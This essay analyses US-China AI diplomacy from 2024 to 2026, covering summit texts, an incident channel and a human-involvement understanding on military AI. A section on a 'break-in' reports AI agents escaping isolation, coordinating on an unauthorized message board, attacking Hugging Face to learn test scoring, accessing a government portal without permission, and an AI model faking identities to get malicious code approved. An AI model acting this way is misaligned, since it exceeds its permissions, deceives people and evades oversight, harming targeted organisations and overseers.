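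Elites seem to be a tighter constraint than the public on any measure that needs a vote. A majority of Americans might accept verified limits if trusted leaders in both parties recommended them, but there is no sign yet that 60 senators would support them. In China the leadership decides, and it suspects the motives of the Americans proposing a slowdown. In Washington, public opinion matters more through what legislators assume it to be when they vote, and their assumptions may be wrong.

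## The US-China AI talks of 2024 to 2026

No legislator in either country has yet had to vote on an AI agreement with the other. Since 2024 the two governments have produced a few sentences of matching text, a plan for an incident channel, and a promise about military AI known mainly from one American official's account. This short record shows what leaders did in practice when they had a rival, voters and a choice of legal form to consider.

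### Geneva, Lima and the pause

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, and a State Department official led the American side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting. On the same day, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, chips and other goods.

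Biden and Xi made more progress when they met in Lima on November 16, 2024. Both governments affirmed in their accounts of the meeting that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This political commitment required nothing new of the United States, which had already made the same promise, as had Britain and France. Biden also had no more elections to worry about, because his party had lost the presidency 11 days earlier. The timing may mean little, though, because the Lima summit had been scheduled long before the election.

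Donald Trump took office two months later, and the official AI talks lapsed. He escalated a trade war with China in 2025, then met Xi in Busan that October. Officials held their next AI dialogue in September 2026, 28 months after the Geneva talks.

### Beijing and Washington

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing on the subject, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals of any kind. Analysts at Fudan University thought the meeting had helped move AI into a more pragmatic dialogue. By July 21, Reuters was reporting plans for official AI talks, the first under Trump, according to Asia Times (2026).

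Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Trump's officials were discussing AI guardrails that he was rejecting in public, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spent part of the previous weekend on the incident channel (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Yet on September 24, the day of the main meeting, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

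Trump was wrong about China's position, or at least described it loosely. At that meeting Xi proposed continuing the AI dialogue and jointly guarding against "the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Xi also spoke of exchanging views on "risks and benefits", a phrase both governments used in their announcements. Officials had probably settled that wording before Trump said he wanted nothing to change.

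The White House announced the results late on Friday, September 25, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government published its own list the next day. The table compares the AI passage quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) with the version in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which the State Council also published.

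| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
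| Vocabulary | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Says nothing about the term and uses "AI" throughout |

The passages are so similar that officials must have negotiated them almost word by word. The two governments' wording differed more on other subjects, such as Iran. The White House announced an agreement that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, while Beijing wrote that Iran should honor its commitment not to develop one.

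The small disagreement over vocabulary shows how each leader can present the same deal differently at home. Trump calls AI "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Chinese officials let him announce that they had accepted the term and then did not use it. They may have wanted to avoid appearing to take instructions from Washington, or they may simply have kept the ordinary word.

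Neither government explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz adds that nobody outside the talks knows what each side would have to tell the other. Both texts promise to establish the channel, but that does not mean a working one exists. The Chinese list included a separate plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

It is also unclear whether the November exchange was supposed to be the next meeting between Trump and Xi, as The Korea Times understood it, or a dialogue specifically about AI, as ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) described it. If The Korea Times was right, the leaders kept the promise by discussing AI when they met. If they had not discussed it, few voters in either country would have known whether they had reason to complain.

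### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Pacific economies. Some headlines afterwards announced an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase to an NBC interview in which Trump said that he and Xi both thought at least minimum guardrails would be a good idea, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The phrase is therefore Trump's description of a conversation, and there is no sign that the two governments negotiated it as they had the September text.

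The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Bessent's two versions would have different effects. If an officer orders an attack using drones that choose their own targets, the attack satisfies the second version because a human launched it. But the first version rules it out, because the drones make military decisions without anyone's involvement. A missile defense system that fires automatically would raise the same problem, unless the two governments decided that shooting down a missile was not a "major" action. Both versions cover far more than the Lima statement, which was only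 about nuclear weapons. They also require less, because a human can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it.

It is uncertain whether Beijing accepts either version. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for keeping AI under human control, but he could support this general principle without limiting any weapon. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

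One-sided American accounts warrant some caution. After the Beijing summit in May, the White House announced that Xi shared the goals of keeping nuclear weapons from Iran and removing them from North Korea. The Arms Control Association noted in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) that Chinese statements affirmed neither goal. But in Lima, Xi had accepted human control over nuclear weapons, so he could plausibly have agreed to a vague extension of that principle. Bessent probably described a real exchange, though the two leaders may have left it with different ideas of what they had promised.

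### The break-in and the president's change of tone

While diplomats prepared the September summit, Americans were learning that AI agents could cause trouble without being told to. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and California sued the company over it in November.

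Beijing would have had good reason to want a warning about the break-in through an incident channel, because Chinese developers publish models on Hugging Face. But the American proposal was for alerts about incidents that threaten national security, and Washington could have decided that an attack by one company's agents on another company did not qualify.

There were other incidents. In June an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. In August the public learned that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to get malicious code approved. A researcher, Jacob Coxon, then publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Within weeks the heads of several leading developers had called for slower development.

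Trump at first dismissed the warnings, calling them a "HOAX" on September 14 and complaining of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers (Zapler 2026, *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism*). By early October he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to deal with AI, led by the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Then in Shenzhen, on the day he discussed minimum guardrails with Xi, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

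This is a change of tone, because a president who thinks a danger is a hoax would see no need for guardrails against it. There is much less evidence of a change in policy. Trump's government was already negotiating the incident channel within a week of the "hoax" remark, and in Shenzhen he still rejected the kind of rule that would restrict an American company.

### Agreements that needed no vote

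Putnam's theory implies that leaders who expect opposition at home will choose legal forms that need fewer approvals. Every result of these talks fits this prediction. The Lima statement, the dialogue and the incident channel are all political commitments. Bessent's military understanding seems to be only spoken, so the duty to report important non-binding arrangements to Congress may not cover it.

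The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because countries don't normally use treaties to set up telephone lines. Showing that fear of ratification shaped the result would require a stronger proposal that negotiators dropped because they expected to lose a vote. Examples include John F. Kennedy's complete test ban and the binding targets that American officials kept out of the Paris Agreement. No comparable AI proposal has become public. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that the United States rejects "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan), which suggests that the administration does not want binding limits, rather than that it wants them but cannot get them through the Senate.

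The difficulty of verification would also lead the two governments to promise little, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Biden and Xi promised that humans would control missile launches, even though neither government can reliably check whether a human approved a launch by the other. They could make that promise because neither seems to have wanted a machine to make the decision. Verification matters when a country could gain a lot by cheating, as it could with a cap on computing power, and the talks have not publicly reached anything of that kind.

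Several of the other predictions remain untested. There is no public sign that American negotiators used a hostile Senate to get better terms. Neither leader has clearly broken an AI promise, so nobody knows whether voters or Party elites would punish him for doing so. The promises are vague enough that it might be hard to tell if one had been broken.

### Did either leader lose support?

If Trump lost any support by appearing soft on China in the AI arrangements, the loss is hard to see in the polls. In a September poll that Zapler cites, 57 percent of Americans gave him poor marks for his handling of AI and 23 percent approved. His ratings were almost the same in the November Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, taken after the channel and the dialogue had become public. Because the two polls sampled different groups, comparing them could miss a small loss of support, but not a collapse.

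Other issues explain the Republicans' loss in the midterm elections much better than a telephone line to Beijing does. In an August poll, 48 percent of voters said the cost of living would matter most to their vote, and a majority of Americans opposed the war with Iran. The Democratic senators who protested during Xi's visit were worried about chips. Even the Heritage Foundation, a conservative institution which had reason to object to a soft policy on China, described the May summit as managing tensions and limiting risks while competition continued.

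Perhaps Trump avoided political damage by looking tough on China at the same time. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. Bessent praised the military understanding but said American companies had to keep their lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Biden's government had done much the same, announcing tariffs on the day of the Geneva talks and tightening chip controls about two weeks after the Lima statement.

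This pattern resembles the ratification premium that Kreps and colleagues describe, in which a president compensates hawks for a concession. But Washington has taken so many measures against Chinese technology since 2022 that some were bound to fall close to a meeting. The November chip rule also came during a scandal over alleged Chinese spying at Nvidia, which gave the administration a separate reason to act. And Trump was openly friendly towards Xi, which a president who feared looking soft on China would be unlikely to be. In Shenzhen he hugged Xi and called him "my friend", according to Ng.

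Xi seemed equally relaxed. He met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators had claimed that Washington asked for the AI talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. A Chinese reader of that account would see the talks as an American concession.

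The September text also promised a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", which suits a public that cares about equal treatment. This evidence suggests that talks without inspections or unequal limits were easy for Xi to defend. They may still have hurt him politically, because foreigners would not hear senior Party officials complain.

### Did opinion change the president's tone?

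Most Americans wanted AI to slow down or face stricter rules well before Trump said he didn't mind guardrails, so his change of tone cannot have created that opinion. The share giving him poor marks on AI had also already risen by 7 points between March and September.

Voters' unease about AI came before his change in tone but did not necessarily cause it, since they had been uneasy for years without moving him. He stopped talking about a hoax in the weeks before an election, which looks like a response to voters, but he kept his more cautious tone afterward. He may have changed his mind, or losing Congress may have increased the pressure on him.

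Zapler notes that Trump's positions on tariffs and the Iran war were also unpopular. Only a third of adults approved of his handling of tariffs, and 56 percent opposed the war, yet as of late September he had not given up either policy. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that unpopularity alone is not enough to make him change a policy.

AI was different in at least two ways. The executives whose companies he was defending had asked for restraint, and AI agents had just done something alarming that nobody could blame on his opponents. Public opinion probably mattered mostly because it made listening to the executives politically useful. Speaking cautiously also required little of him, since he could accept guardrails in principle while opposing any regulation strong enough to worry investors.

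Public opinion contributed less to the agreement with China than to the change of tone. Trump and Xi were already discussing guardrails in May, before the break-in, and officials were planning the dialogue in July, before the executives' warnings. Alarm at home may have helped turn those plans into an announcement, but it did not make the announcement more ambitious. The White House offered a dialogue and a channel, although voters wanted AI development slowed.

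### Trade, cyberattacks and friendship

The trade truce may explain most of what happened. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interpreted Xi's talk of "strategic stability" in May as an attempt to extend the truce, gain time and hold off new tariffs and export controls. An AI dialogue would keep the Americans interested without requiring much of China. Bessent handled the AI channel alongside trade, and in September the leaders extended the truce by two months. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed in Shenzhen, thought the two sides might want to build trust by starting with relatively easy subjects, and he counted AI among the difficult ones. That may be why they agreed only on the easiest parts of AI.

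Fear of cyberattacks explains some details better than trade does. Both governments have reasons to worry about criminals or terrorists using AI, whatever their citizens think. Xi's proposal to guard against malicious use and the American proposal for security alerts both fit that concern. The military understanding does not, because it covers decisions that each government's own military might hand to AI.

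Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". If he is right, the AI arrangements could end when either man leaves office. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that personal diplomacy was important but that the new working-level channels looked like an attempt to make stability more durable. Whether the channels are durable will only become clear when the leaders quarrel or one of them leaves office.

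These explanations don't exclude one another, and they are compatible with domestic opinion having some influence. They are hard to tell apart because nearly all of them predict a modest, non-binding arrangement. With only two American presidents, one Chinese leader and a handful of meetings to study, the effect of public opinion can't be separated from the effects of trade or friendship. The talks have also avoided everything that would test the public's tolerance, so they provide no evidence of how Americans would react to Chinese inspectors or Party officials to a cap on computing power. Minutes of the negotiations might show what each side considered and rejected, but historians will probably wait a long time for them.

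Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit at Trump's golf club in Miami, and the trade truce is set to expire on January 10, 2027. They still have to settle the tariff cuts. If the AI dialogue continues after the truce collapses, that would show it did not depend on trade alone. A Chinese text repeating Bessent's rule about military operations would show that Xi had agreed to it.
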